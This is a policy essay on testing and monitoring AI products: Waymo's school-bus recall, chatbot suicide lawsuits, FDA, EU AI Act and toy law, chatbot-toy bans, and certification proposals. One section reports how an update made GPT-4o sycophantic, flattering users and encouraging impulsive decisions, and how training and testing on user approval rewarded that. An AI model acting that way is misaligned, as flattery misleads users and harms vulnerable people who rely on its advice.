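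Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, when they analysed a rise in the rate at which the company's cars passed stopped school buses. The company later determined that the first known case was on September 22, so monitoring had not revealed the fault at once. The fix was complete on November 17, eight weeks after that case. In those eight weeks police issued 12 citations, the last on November 14, and no car hit anyone.

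NHTSA learned of the problem from a news report about a single bus in Atlanta, not through its crash-reporting rules, because there had been no crash. It reasoned that other cases were likely because so many miles had been driven. Few AI products are filmed by someone else's cameras, but much of the later evidence in this case came from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles.

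Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had recorded five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, though the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, describes another incident in January. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers passed the same bus, which gives some support to Waymo's comparison. The case also shows that the staff who advise the cars are part of the product, and a test of the software alone would not have covered them.

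On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and a car gets a citation only if someone records what it did.

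The citation rate should also be measured per stopped school bus the cars meet, not per mile. Twelve citations in eight weeks, at two million miles a week, is one per 1.3 million miles. If the cars met a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, that would be one citation for about every 130 buses. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars have met since, and how many they passed.

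### An update that users liked too much

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, an unusually frank account of how the update passed the company's checks.

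OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company had also run an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, so it relied on the favourable results and released the model.

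The A/B test was misleading in this case because people tend to enjoy agreement, so a more sycophantic model can score better with them. OpenAI had also begun to use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and it concluded that this had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Both the training and the test therefore relied partly on users' approval and could miss sycophancy for the same reason.

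After the update's release, users posted examples of the model's absurd praise, and within two days OpenAI acknowledged a problem. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and give testers' impressions more weight even when quantitative results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first, and to announce even subtle ones. These changes are sensible, though OpenAI both wrote them and judges whether it has followed them. Letting a tester's doubts delay a launch is probably the most useful change, because a new kind of failure will not have a test yet.

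Monitoring caught the flattery quickly because it was obvious. If a model had agreed only slightly too often with people in distress, the fault might have gone unnoticed for months. OpenAI wrote that it had not paid enough attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### Suicidal users and the question of cause

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could change the figure considerably.

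The number shows how many people in danger a chatbot must be ready for. It does not show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them, since many would have felt the same without it.

Lawsuits have disclosed more about individual cases. Megan Garcia sued the AI companion company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. They alleged in their complaint that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nothing had ended the conversations. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began before he started using it.

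Both accounts could be true. If so, the company's monitoring detected a boy in danger hundreds of times, and the only response was advice he could ignore. This would be strong evidence of a fault in the product, and it comes from logs that no outsider would have seen without a lawsuit.

It is harder to tell whether the fault caused his death, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among them even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of those people would have used it in their last weeks. So even a long list of deaths that followed chatbot conversations can't show that chatbots raise the suicide rate.

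The same calculation does not show that chatbots are harmless. If they raised the suicide rate by 5%, about 3,600 more people would die each year, and this would be hard to detect among the other 72,000 deaths. A 5% fall would be equally hard to detect. Court cases would look much the same either way, because people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide do not sue.

A single case can still be good evidence about how harm happens. A transcript shows whether the chatbot discouraged someone from telling their family or gave them dangerous information. The evidence that the chatbot caused the harm is stronger if unconnected users have similar conversations, if the person's condition worsened after the chatbot's behaviour changed, or if such conversations become rarer when the company removes a feature. A company could measure the size of the effect by giving an improved safeguard to randomly chosen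 users a few weeks before the rest and comparing the two groups. Settlements rarely help establish the cause. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others in January 2026, so no court will decide what caused those deaths.

### Who reports harm, and what nobody reports

Medicine has the most developed reporting system. Makers of medical devices in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, and the FDA publishes the reports. The agency warns that they can't be used to calculate how often harm occurs. In 2025, Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined the reports on AI devices and judged the system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety. The system was built for devices that break, but an AI device may work as designed and still give a wrong answthat nobody connects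 with it. If a health chatbot does not legally count as a device, its maker does not have to file these reports.

For other AI products, Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting failures. Volunteers partly fill the gap. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mostly from news stories, held 1,200 incidents by October 2025.

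Abraham and colleagues tested how well such a database reflects reality. They chose incidents involving self-driving cars because California requires companies to report every collision. The database contained 75 incidents over more than ten years, and each took an average of 170 days to be added. The researchers found no significant correlation between its numbers and those in the compulsory reports. News outlets cover what is new or shocking, so their coverage is a poor guide to how often something happens.

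The numbers can still spread. In early 2026, a blog post by the same database described fraud with faked voices and faces as a default business model for criminals. Four days later, Abraham and colleagues write, the *Guardian* ran a headline that called the post a study and referred to fraud on an industrial scale. Such databases are much more useful as a source of situations to test. A toy maker could read every incident involving a child and test whether its own toy would do the same.

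Complaints to the maker or a regulator arrive sooner, but they come only from people who noticed the harm, blamed the product and knew where to report it. A four-year-old will not file a complaint about a toy. If a chatbot tells a man with stroke symptoms to wait until morning and he dies, his family may never learn that he had asked it.

The company's logs are the most complete source because they include conversations that nobody complained about, and so provide the total needed to calculate how often problems occur. They also contain some of people's most private writing. A company can reduce the intrusion by having software count risky conversations without showing them to staff, and by asking users for permission before a person reads any. Deleting logs quickly also protects privacy, but it can destroy evidence. Curio deletes its toy's transcripts after 90 days, so a parent who notices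 a change in a child after six months would have no transcripts left to show an investigator.

Even complete logs don't show what happened after the conversation ended. A reviewer can see that a chatbot told someone to stay at home, but not whether that person recovered. Harms that build up slowly, such as dependence or a child's loss of interest in friends, may not appear in any single conversation. To look for these harms, companies have to follow a sample of users over months, as in the trials described earlier.

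Reading a random sample of conversations finds few rare harms, for the same reason that the monthly checks in Utah's acne pilot could miss dangerous prescriptions. Software that picks out likely emergencies for a doctor to read would find many more of these harms, but it would miss any it doesn't recognize.

### When monitoring can replace testing before sale

Relying on monitoring means accepting that some people will be harmed before the maker reacts. A rough estimate of how many is

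k / r + h × d

where k is the number of reports it takes to convince the maker, r is the share of harms that anyone reports, h is the number of people harmed per day, and d is the number of days between the last harm needed to convince the maker and the moment it stops the product. The values below are invented.

| | Shopping agent orders the wrong item | Health chatbot misses an emergency |
|---|---|---|
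| Reports needed (k) | 10 | 5 |
| Share of harms reported (r) | 50% | 1% |
| People harmed per day (h) | 100 | 10 |
| Days until the maker stops it (d) | 1 | 30 |
| People harmed before it stops | 120 | 800 |

The shopping agent fails ten times as often, but it harms fewer people before its maker stops it, and all of them can return what they received. Months of testing would prevent a hundred refunds but delay a useful product. When harm is frequent, visible and reversible, a maker can reasonably do modest testing, release the product to a limited group and correct it as reports come in.

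This doesn't work for the chatbot. It does harm in only a small share of its conversations, few people report the harm, and nobody can undo it. The 800 people would be harmed before the maker learned what it could have learned from test conversations. This also doesn't work for delayed harm. If a child's dependence on a toy takes a year to become obvious, every child who gets the toy in that year is exposed before the first report.

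Some products, such as Waymo's cars, fall in between. Their school-bus fault was visible and appeared quickly, but any car with the fault could have killed a child, and the lack of collisions may have been partly luck. For a fault like that, the maker should stop the affected operation after the first confirmed case and then investigate. The Austin schools asked for roughly this when they wanted Waymo's cars kept off nearby roads at pick-up and drop-off times.

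Testing cannot replace monitoring either. Only years of public driving can show how often a self-driving car kills people, and updates keep changing the product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's findings may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend automatic monitoring of the parts that change fast, with a new review after each major release or serious incident. A maker that promises to watch for a severe harm still owes its first customers some evidence that the harm is unlikely.

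### What must be ready on the first day

A maker that plans to rely even partly on monitoring should set it up before launch, starting with logs. Each record needs the software version, the standing instructions in force, which guardrails were triggered and what the product did next. Without the version number, engineers could not have traced Waymo's fault to one release. The maker also has to count ordinary use from the start, because it can't reconstruct the denominator for incident rates later.

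The next requirement is a *reporting channel* that suits the people likely to see the harm. A button in the app is enough for a shopping agent. A talking toy needs a phone number on its label that a parent or teacher can call, and a driverless car needs one that a bystander can read. Somebody qualified should read urgent reports the same day. According to the complaint in the Raine case, the software raised hundreds of flags, so the problem was apparently not a lack of detection.

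Before sale, while it has nothing to lose by them, the maker should set *stop thresholds*, the numbers of failures at which it will withdraw a product or feature. Suppose it claims that its health chatbot misses no more than one emergency in 10,000, and users describe 20,000 emergencies a month. It should expect at most two misses a month. If the claim were true, six or more would occur in only about 1.7% of months, so six confirmed misses would be a reasonable threshold for withdrawing the feature. The maker has to count misses by reviewing conversations, because hundreds could occur before it receives six complaints. For some events, such as a toy encouraging a child to self-harm, the threshold should be one. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the product's sales should have the authority to act when a threshold is reached.

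Finally, the maker needs a *way to roll back*. It should keep the previous version ready to run and practise the switch, which took even OpenAI about a day. A first release has no earlier version, so its maker needs a reduced mode instead. A toy could read only fixed stories, and a health chatbot could give only emergency numbers and general information.

Companion products need extra care because taking away a familiar version can itself upset people. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. The maker of a companion product should decide in advance how it will explain a sudden change to users who depend on it, and where it will send those who need immediate help.

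## What product law requires before an AI product is sold

The law requires only some of the tests, trials and monitoring described so far, and how much it requires depends on the product's legal category. Five questions help compare the categories: who tests the product, what standard it must meet, whether the tests must cover misuse and real users, what the maker must do after sale, and what happens when the software changes.

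### When a health chatbot is a medical device

In the United States, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease. Two identical chatbots can therefore fall under different rules because their makers describe them differently. According to *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, section 520(o)(1)(B) of the federal food and drug act excludes software that is meant only to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. An app that promises to help people relax is a wellness product, but the same app would be a device if it promised to treat an anxiety disorder.

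The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains how the agency applies the distinction. It replaced a 2019 version on January 6 and contains only nonbinding recommendations. Covington's lawyers thought it introduced some new ambiguities. The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software the same day, according to Boubker (2026) in *Digital Health Policy*. The exemption for that software covers tools for health professionals, who can check the reasoning behind a recommendation, so it does not cover a chatbot that advises patients directly.

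An older FDA policy may matter more. It lists software that may count as a device but against which the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules. The list includes programs that ask users about their symptoms and recommend a suitable type of care. The agency wrote it before today's chatbots existed, and it is unclear whether the list covers a language model that tells someone with asthma to go to hospital. If it does, a triage chatbot could be a medical device and still reach the public without any review.

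### How the FDA reviews a device

Most moderate-risk devices take the *510(k)* route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can go through *De Novo* review, in which the FDA decides which controls it needs. The riskiest devices need *premarket approval*, which normally requires clinical trials. On every route, the maker produces the evidence and FDA staff judge it.

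A chatbot that treats depression would probably need De Novo review, because there is no equivalent product to compare it with. Later rivals could then use it as their point of comparison. The tests that the FDA accepted for it would influence the tests required of those rivals, so a weak first review could lead to weaker testing of later products.

Device makers must also consider foreseeable misuse when they analyse risks, and the FDA often expects usability tests with the kind of people who will use the product. The FDA sets no general limit on how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice.

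In November 2025 the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers about AI for mental health. The agency's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines the products under discussion as those intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including products that help patients reach a professional. The panel discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then versions for sale without a prescription and for younger patients.

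Ami Bhatt, chair of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, said at the start of its meeting that it would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, which people already use, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* notes that the FDA does not regulate most of the AI mental health tools now available. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* says the agency is only beginning to develop a framework for the products it does regulate.

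European law also starts from the purpose the maker states. If a chatbot is meant to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, its maker generally needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The maker must also present a clinical evaluation. A company that describes its chatbot as a source of general information may avoid both.

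### Self-certified cars and approved ones

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars before sale. The standards cover brakes, lights, airbags and other equipment, but not how well software drives. NHTSA buys some models, tests them against the standards and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. California also requires permits for driverless cars, but many states require much less.

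In Europe, where cars need type approval, a *technical service* appointed by the approval authority tests the representative car. If adopted, UN Regulation No. 185 would add to this system the safety case, the audit and the officials' own check tests. Its counterpart, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no effect in the United States until NHTSA makes it a federal standard.

Under type approval, someone other than the maker examines the evidence before a car reaches the public. This can also delay a good car. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, the best evidence that any self-driving car is safe, were driven in the United States, which did not require federal approval first. That record does little to justify self-certification in general, because the same rules would let a less careful company launch in the same way.

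### What toy laboratories test

For toys, however, the United States is stricter about who does the testing. Federal law requires an outside laboratory to test nearly every children's product. According to CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance*, the agency has accepted more than 600 laboratories worldwide, each to test for compliance with particular rules. Once the product passes, the manufacturer or importer issues a Children's Product Certificate. Since July 8, 2026, importers of most regulated products have had to file their certificates electronically with customs.

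The laboratory also has to allow for misuse, so staff drop toys, twist them and pull at their parts, as children do. But each test checks compliance with a written rule, and there is no rule on what a toy may say. The CPSC can therefore accept a laboratory to measure lead in paint, but not to judge a toy's conversation.

The outside tests apply to products meant for children 12 or younger. Many of the AI toys that campaigners found on Amazon were listed for ages 16 to 18, which would have exempted them if that age range were credible. The CPSC also considers packaging and advertising, so a stuffed panda promoted for three-year-olds would probably still count as a children's product.

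Under the EU's 2009 toy directive, a maker can itself declare that a toy complies if official European standards cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise an outside examiner, called a notified body, has to examine a sample. No such standard covers conversation, but the directive's detailed requirements concern physical, chemical and electrical dangers, so the maker of a talking toy can argue that the toy doesn't need an outside examination. The EU's new toy regulation, number 2025/2509, adds children's mental health to the safety assessment and applies from August 1, 2030.

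Britain still uses its Toys (Safety) Regulations of 2011, which follow the older European model. The 2024 study for the Office for Product Safety and Standards used only desk research, with no toy testing. Most of what is known in Britain about how these toys interact with children comes from the Cambridge play sessions, which no law required. J. Paul Wright of the British campaign group Alliance 4 Children told Giella that the government has the power to act but has not yet used it. Parliament passed an act in 2025 that lets ministers write product rules covering software.

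### Other goods and the threat of a lawsuit

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers risks that more specific product laws do not cover. Before sale, the maker must analyse the product's risks and keep the analysis on file. It must consider foreseeable use, vulnerable customers such as children, and whether the product can learn or change. After a serious accident, it must notify the authorities. The regulation does not require an outside test or a trial with users, and the maker decides what counts as a pass in its own tests. The regulation clearly applies to a talking lamp, but it is less clear whether it applies to an app sold without hardware.

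The United States has no equivalent duty to analyse every product before it is sold. Many household goods need only meet the specific standards that apply to them, if any. However, a company that learns of a dangerous defect must report it to the CPSC within 24 hours.

Even where the law requires no test, the risk of paying damages may persuade a company to run one. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. If the company refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

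The directive also covers component makers, so the company that supplies the model inside a talking toy panda may be liable as well as the toy company. But people have to know what happened before they can sue, so liability works best for harms that leave clear evidence.

### The EU's route for high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general law on testing AI before sale, though it applies its strictest rules only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is on the act's own list, which includes screening job applicants and recognising emotions from a face or voice. It can also be high-risk if it is, or is a *safety component* of, a product that existing EU safety law covers, such as a medical device or a toy, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

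The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, redefined a safety component as a part that is meant to reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. AI that only adds convenience does not count. A chatbot in a talking toy panda is not meant to prevent accidents, but if it tells a child where to find knives, it has arguably failed in a way that endangers the child. The amendments do not settle whether such a chatbot is a safety component. They do establish that a toy with a wireless connection is not high-risk merely because radio law requires an outside assessor to check it for interference.

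A high-risk system has to meet several requirements, of which two matter most for testing.

- Article 9 requires the maker to identify risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must deal with them in the order that safety engineers use, from safer design to safeguards to warnings. It must test before sale, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has fixed in advance, and must consider the effects on children.
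- Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness to errors and resistance to attack. The maker has to state the accuracy in the instructions.

The word "probabilistic" is welcome because an AI product will sometimes fail, and a probabilistic threshold limits how often. But the maker chooses the limit, which only has to be appropriate for the intended use. One company could allow one dangerous answer in 100 conversations, while a stricter one that allowed one in 10,000 would need about a hundred times as many tests to support its claim. The act allows trials in real conditions under safeguards but does not require them.

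Article 43 sets out who checks that a system meets the requirements. For most uses on the act's list, the maker carries out an *internal check*: it reviews its own quality system and documents, then signs a declaration. Makers of systems that recognise emotions can rely on an internal check only if they have applied official standards. Makers of products follow the procedure in the relevant product law. Where that law lets them avoid a notified body by applying standards, the amended article allows this only if they have also applied standards or official specifications for all of the AI requirements.

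Those standards are late. The European Union gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the rules, along with delays in appointing national authorities. If a toy's AI counts as high-risk and the standards are still missing when the rules start, the toy maker will have to go to a notified body, which would have to assess the toy's conversation without an agreed test.

After sale, Article 72 requires the maker to monitor the product according to a written plan. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for this plan by September 2, 2027. Article 73 requires the maker to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. Most incidents involving medical devices are instead reported through those devices' own system.

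### When the rules start, and what they leave out

Under the official text of the AI Act, the high-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027 for uses on the act's list, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Many summaries predate the July amendments and still give August 2026 or August 2027. Articles 72 and 73 were not postponed, but they concern high-risk systems, so they should have little effect before those dates.

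Products already on sale before those dates are exempt. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A toy launched in July 2028 could therefore stay in shops for years. The exemption spares makers from recertifying old stock, but it also discourages them from thoroughly repairing a flawed product, since the repaired version might have to comply with the whole act.

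Almost none of these rules apply to self-driving cars. The act leaves those cars to vehicle law, which is supposed to adopt corresponding requirements later. The July amendments extended this approach to machinery.

Most consumer chatbots also fall outside the high-risk rules. A general assistant, a companion app, a shopping agent or a chatbot that offers health information without a medical purpose is normally neither a regulated product nor a listed high-risk use. A companion app would count as emotion recognition, and so be high-risk, if it detected sadness in a user's voice, but not if it inferred sadness from typed words.

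Makers of chatbots outside the high-risk category still have some duties. They must make sure that people know they are talking to AI, and must not exploit a child's vulnerability in ways that are likely to cause significant harm. Since December 2, 2026, they may not sell a system that foreseeably produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual material involving children, unless reasonable safeguards reliably prevent it. Because this European Union ban covers foreseeable misuse, makers of ordinary image generators now have good reason to red-team them before release, but no similar rule covers bad medical advice.

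### What happens when the software changes

The American rule for retesting toys shows how badly older law fits software. If a maker materially changes a children's product, it must have the changed part tested again and issue a new certificate, but only for the rules that the change affects. For example, new paint requires a new lead test, but a new language model affects no rule, so a toy's personality could change overnight without the toy needing a new certificate. Regular retesting of toys in continuous production wouldn't catch this change either, because it repeats the same physical tests.

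Medical device law handles product changes better because it lets the FDA authorise some of them in advance. A maker normally needs a new FDA review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, it has been able to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its first application. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those changes without another review.

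For a triage chatbot, such a plan might allow retraining on new cases as long as the updated version misses no more emergencies than the old one on a fresh, secret set of test cases. The FDA expects the planned changes to be specific, so a maker probably could not get advance approval to replace the whole model with whatever its supplier releases next year.

The AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but if a system keeps learning after sale, the maker doesn't need a new assessment for changes it described in the original one. Both rules push companies to decide how they will judge an update before they have one they want to ship.

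Type approval also covers updates. A UN regulation on vehicle software requires carmakers to track which version each car is running and determine whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the authority must approve the change before the update is released. American companies need no such approval. Waymo needed none for the software release that led its cars to pass stopped school buses, and it would need none today.

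OpenAI also needed no approval for its sycophantic update of April 2025, because a general chatbot has no certificate that an update could invalidate. In Europe, the new liability directive would at least hold a company responsible for a defect it introduced through an update.

### Two states that banned what nobody can test

California and New York have passed temporary bans on chatbot toys rather than wait for a test. California's law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), bans the manufacture and sale of toys that contain a companion chatbot from January 1, 2027 until January 1, 2031. It defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. New York's ban starts on February 22, 2027, lasts five years and covers toys for children aged 12 and under.

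The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state's attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without having to prove that anyone was hurt. California instead relies on the penalties in its existing law on companion chatbots, which lets injured people sue.

Supporters argue that a toy should be safe before it goes on sale, and that nobody can currently show that these toys are. In a statement quoted by Giella, Steve Padilla, who wrote the California bill, said it "lets us hit the pause button" while the state works out proper protections. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, spoke of toys "saying harmful things, planting ideas", as Hughes (2026) reported in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*. A California State Assembly committee analysis cited the toys that gave directions to knives and matches, and the death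 of Sewell Setzer.

Setzer's case is a poor argument for this ban because he used an app, and the ban leaves apps on sale. The better argument is that harms such as dependence develop slowly, so monitoring after sale would find them too late to protect many children. Children also lose little by waiting for a talking bear because they have other toys, whereas someone without a health chatbot may have no other advice.

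The California Legislature's analysis lists the Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association among the bill's opponents. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) called the measure overly broad and warned that it would keep useful technology from children and discourage investment. The criticism of its breadth is largely right. Neither law exempts toys that pass a test, however demanding, so a maker with excellent safeguards is treated the same as one with none. Companies have less reason to pay for trials in homes if they can't sell the toys they test.

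Calling the bans a pause also suggests that someone will use the time. Neither law requires an agency to write a standard, funds research or specifies what evidence would end the ban early. Unless someone else does that work, legislators in 2031 could face the same toys and still have no tests for them.

The definitions also leave gaps. California's ban applies only to chatbots that can sustain a relationship across several interactions. New York uses a definition from an earlier law, which describes a system that retains information from past sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a personal dialogue. A toy that stores nothing after a conversation ends might be legal in both states, even though it could still tell a child where to find matches.

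On balance, the case for a pause is good for toys that chat freely with small children. It is weaker for 15-year-olds, who can open a general chatbot on a phone. New York and California have also passed laws on general chatbots. According to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026), New York now bars companies from offering minors chatbot features that pretend to be human, build emotional dependency or encourage self-harm, with penalties of up to $25,000. California will require chatbot developers to publish a child safety assessment every year and submit to independent audits. These annual audits would be the first outside examination required for many of these products, although they are not tests before sale.

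Other governments have been slower. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* (2026) reported that a bill had been introduced in Congress and that one in Maryland had failed to pass. Pennsylvania legislators have proposed a three-year pause.

### One panda and one chatbot

Suppose a company wants to import a talking panda like the GoLabs one into the United States today, for six-year-olds. It sends samples to an accepted laboratory, which tests the seams, battery compartment, small parts and materials. The company then issues its certificate and files it with customs. The panda's radio must meet federal communications rules, and under children's privacy law the company needs a parent's consent before it collects a child's personal information. No one has to test what the panda says. The company can then sell it wherever a retailer will stock it, except in California from January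 1 and in New York from February 22 if the panda counts as a companion.

In the EU, the same panda needs a CE mark under the toy and radio laws, and the radio rules now include cybersecurity. Under the general safety regulation, the maker must also consider risks that those laws do not cover, such as dangerous advice. These requirements go further than American law, but the maker assesses those risks itself.

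ChatGPT Health faced even fewer requirements. OpenAI says the tool is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and launched it in the United States in January 2026 without an FDA review. No law required OpenAI to have a laboratory test it, to try it on members of the public, or to show how many emergencies it missed. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceptive health claims, but only after the company has made them. California's audits will concern children's safety, so they may never cover the advice given to an adult with asthma.

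OpenAI did not initially offer the tool in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. A version sold in the EU with a stated medical purpose would need a clinical evaluation and probably a notified body's certificate. From August 2028, a new version would also have to meet Articles 9 and 15. OpenAI could try to avoid all these requirements by describing the tool as general information, even if people used it in the same way.

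### The regimes side by side

The table gives the main rules for each category. The row on high-risk AI describes rules that do not yet apply.

| Product | Who tests | Standard | Misuse and user trials | After sale | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device | Maker; FDA reviews the evidence | Equivalence to an existing device, or evidence of safety and effectiveness | Misuse analysis; trials depend on the device | Reports of deaths and serious injuries | New review for significant changes, unless agreed in advance |
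| High-risk AI in the EU, from 2027–28 | Maker or notified body | Articles 9 and 15; official standards late | Misuse yes; trials optional | Monitoring plan and incident reports | New assessment for substantial changes; planned learning exempt |
| US self-driving car | Maker | Equipment rules; none for driving skill | No federal requirement | Crash reports and recalls | No approval needed |
| European self-driving car | Maker and technical service; authority approves | Vehicle rules; safety case under the new UN rules | Foreseeable situations; track and road tests | Monitoring and reports to the authority | Approval if the change affects what the authority approved |
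| US children's toy | Accepted outside laboratory | Physical and chemical rules; none for conversation | Physical misuse only; no trials | Hazard reports and recalls | Retest only if the change affects a rule |
| EU toy, until 2030 | Maker, or notified body where standards fall short | 2009 directive; none for conversation | Children's foreseeable behaviour; no trials | Complaints, reports and recalls | Maker must keep the toy in conformity |
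| Other EU consumer goods | Maker | General duty to be safe | Foreseeable use; no trials | Accident reports and recalls | Whoever makes a substantial change takes on the maker's duties |
| General chatbot in the US | Nobody, before sale | None | None before sale | State laws, including California's audits | No general rule |

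## Independent certificates and retailer checks, and how reliable they have been

In most of the United States, a company can sell a talking toy without an outside check of what the toy says. A careful maker could pay for one, but would probably lose money by doing so in the "market for lemons" described earlier.

Suppose parents would pay $120 for a toy they knew was safe and $60 for one they knew was unsafe, and half the toys on sale are safe. Parents who can't tell them apart will pay about $90 for any toy. If a safe toy costs $40 more to make, a careful maker earns $40 less per sale than a careless one. As careful makers give up, the share of safe toys falls, and so does the price parents will pay. A certificate that parents believed would let safe toys sell for $120 and unsafe ones for $60. The careful maker would then earn $20 more per toy than the careless one, and could spend part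 of that on the certificate.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues doubt that companies can solve this problem by being more open. Publishing a product's weaknesses helps a company's rivals and anyone who wants to sue it, and the company can avoid both by publishing nothing. Professional investors have trouble judging AI companies too. In a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

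### A certificate based on outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing schemes and sets of rules, including the EU's AI Act, in their proposal, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026. They found that none requires evidence that a product benefits its users.

The proposed certificate would cover the product in use, not just the model. Examiners would look at how the company trained the model and set it up for the product's purpose, how it tracks incidents, how users can get mistakes corrected, and what evidence there is of benefit. The certificate would have several levels, like the LEED ratings for green buildings. A company could reach the lowest level with evidence that many careful companies already produce, such as safety tests and incident records, but would need stronger evidence of benefit to go higher. A health chatbot, for example, might move up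 after a randomized trial showed that its users chose the right care more often.

The proposal does not specify who would pay. It requires a certifier with no conflict of interest with the AI industry, which is hard to achieve if AI companies pay the fees. It also sets no maximum failure rate, though the two-stage statistical certificate described earlier could supply one.

The bigger difficulty for testing before sale is that a product nobody has used has no outcomes to measure, so evidence of benefit could come only from a trial. Without one, a new product would probably enter at the lowest level, based on its maker's own records. Having an outsider verify those records helps, but much less than having the outsider test the product.

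A certificate also has little effect if buyers ignore it, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept. They point to SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects customer data, which spread because business customers demanded it from suppliers. Individual parents lack that power over toy makers, but large retailers have it. Governments can also create demand. In June 2026, Connecticut passed a law setting up a pilot in which independent organisations check AI systems against goals set by the state.

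### Auditing the companies behind the models

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would check a company's safety claims against confidential material, including the model's internals, training records and interviews with staff. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour such as false medical information, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

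The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and take less on trust. The proposal recommends that the most advanced developers adopt this level soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

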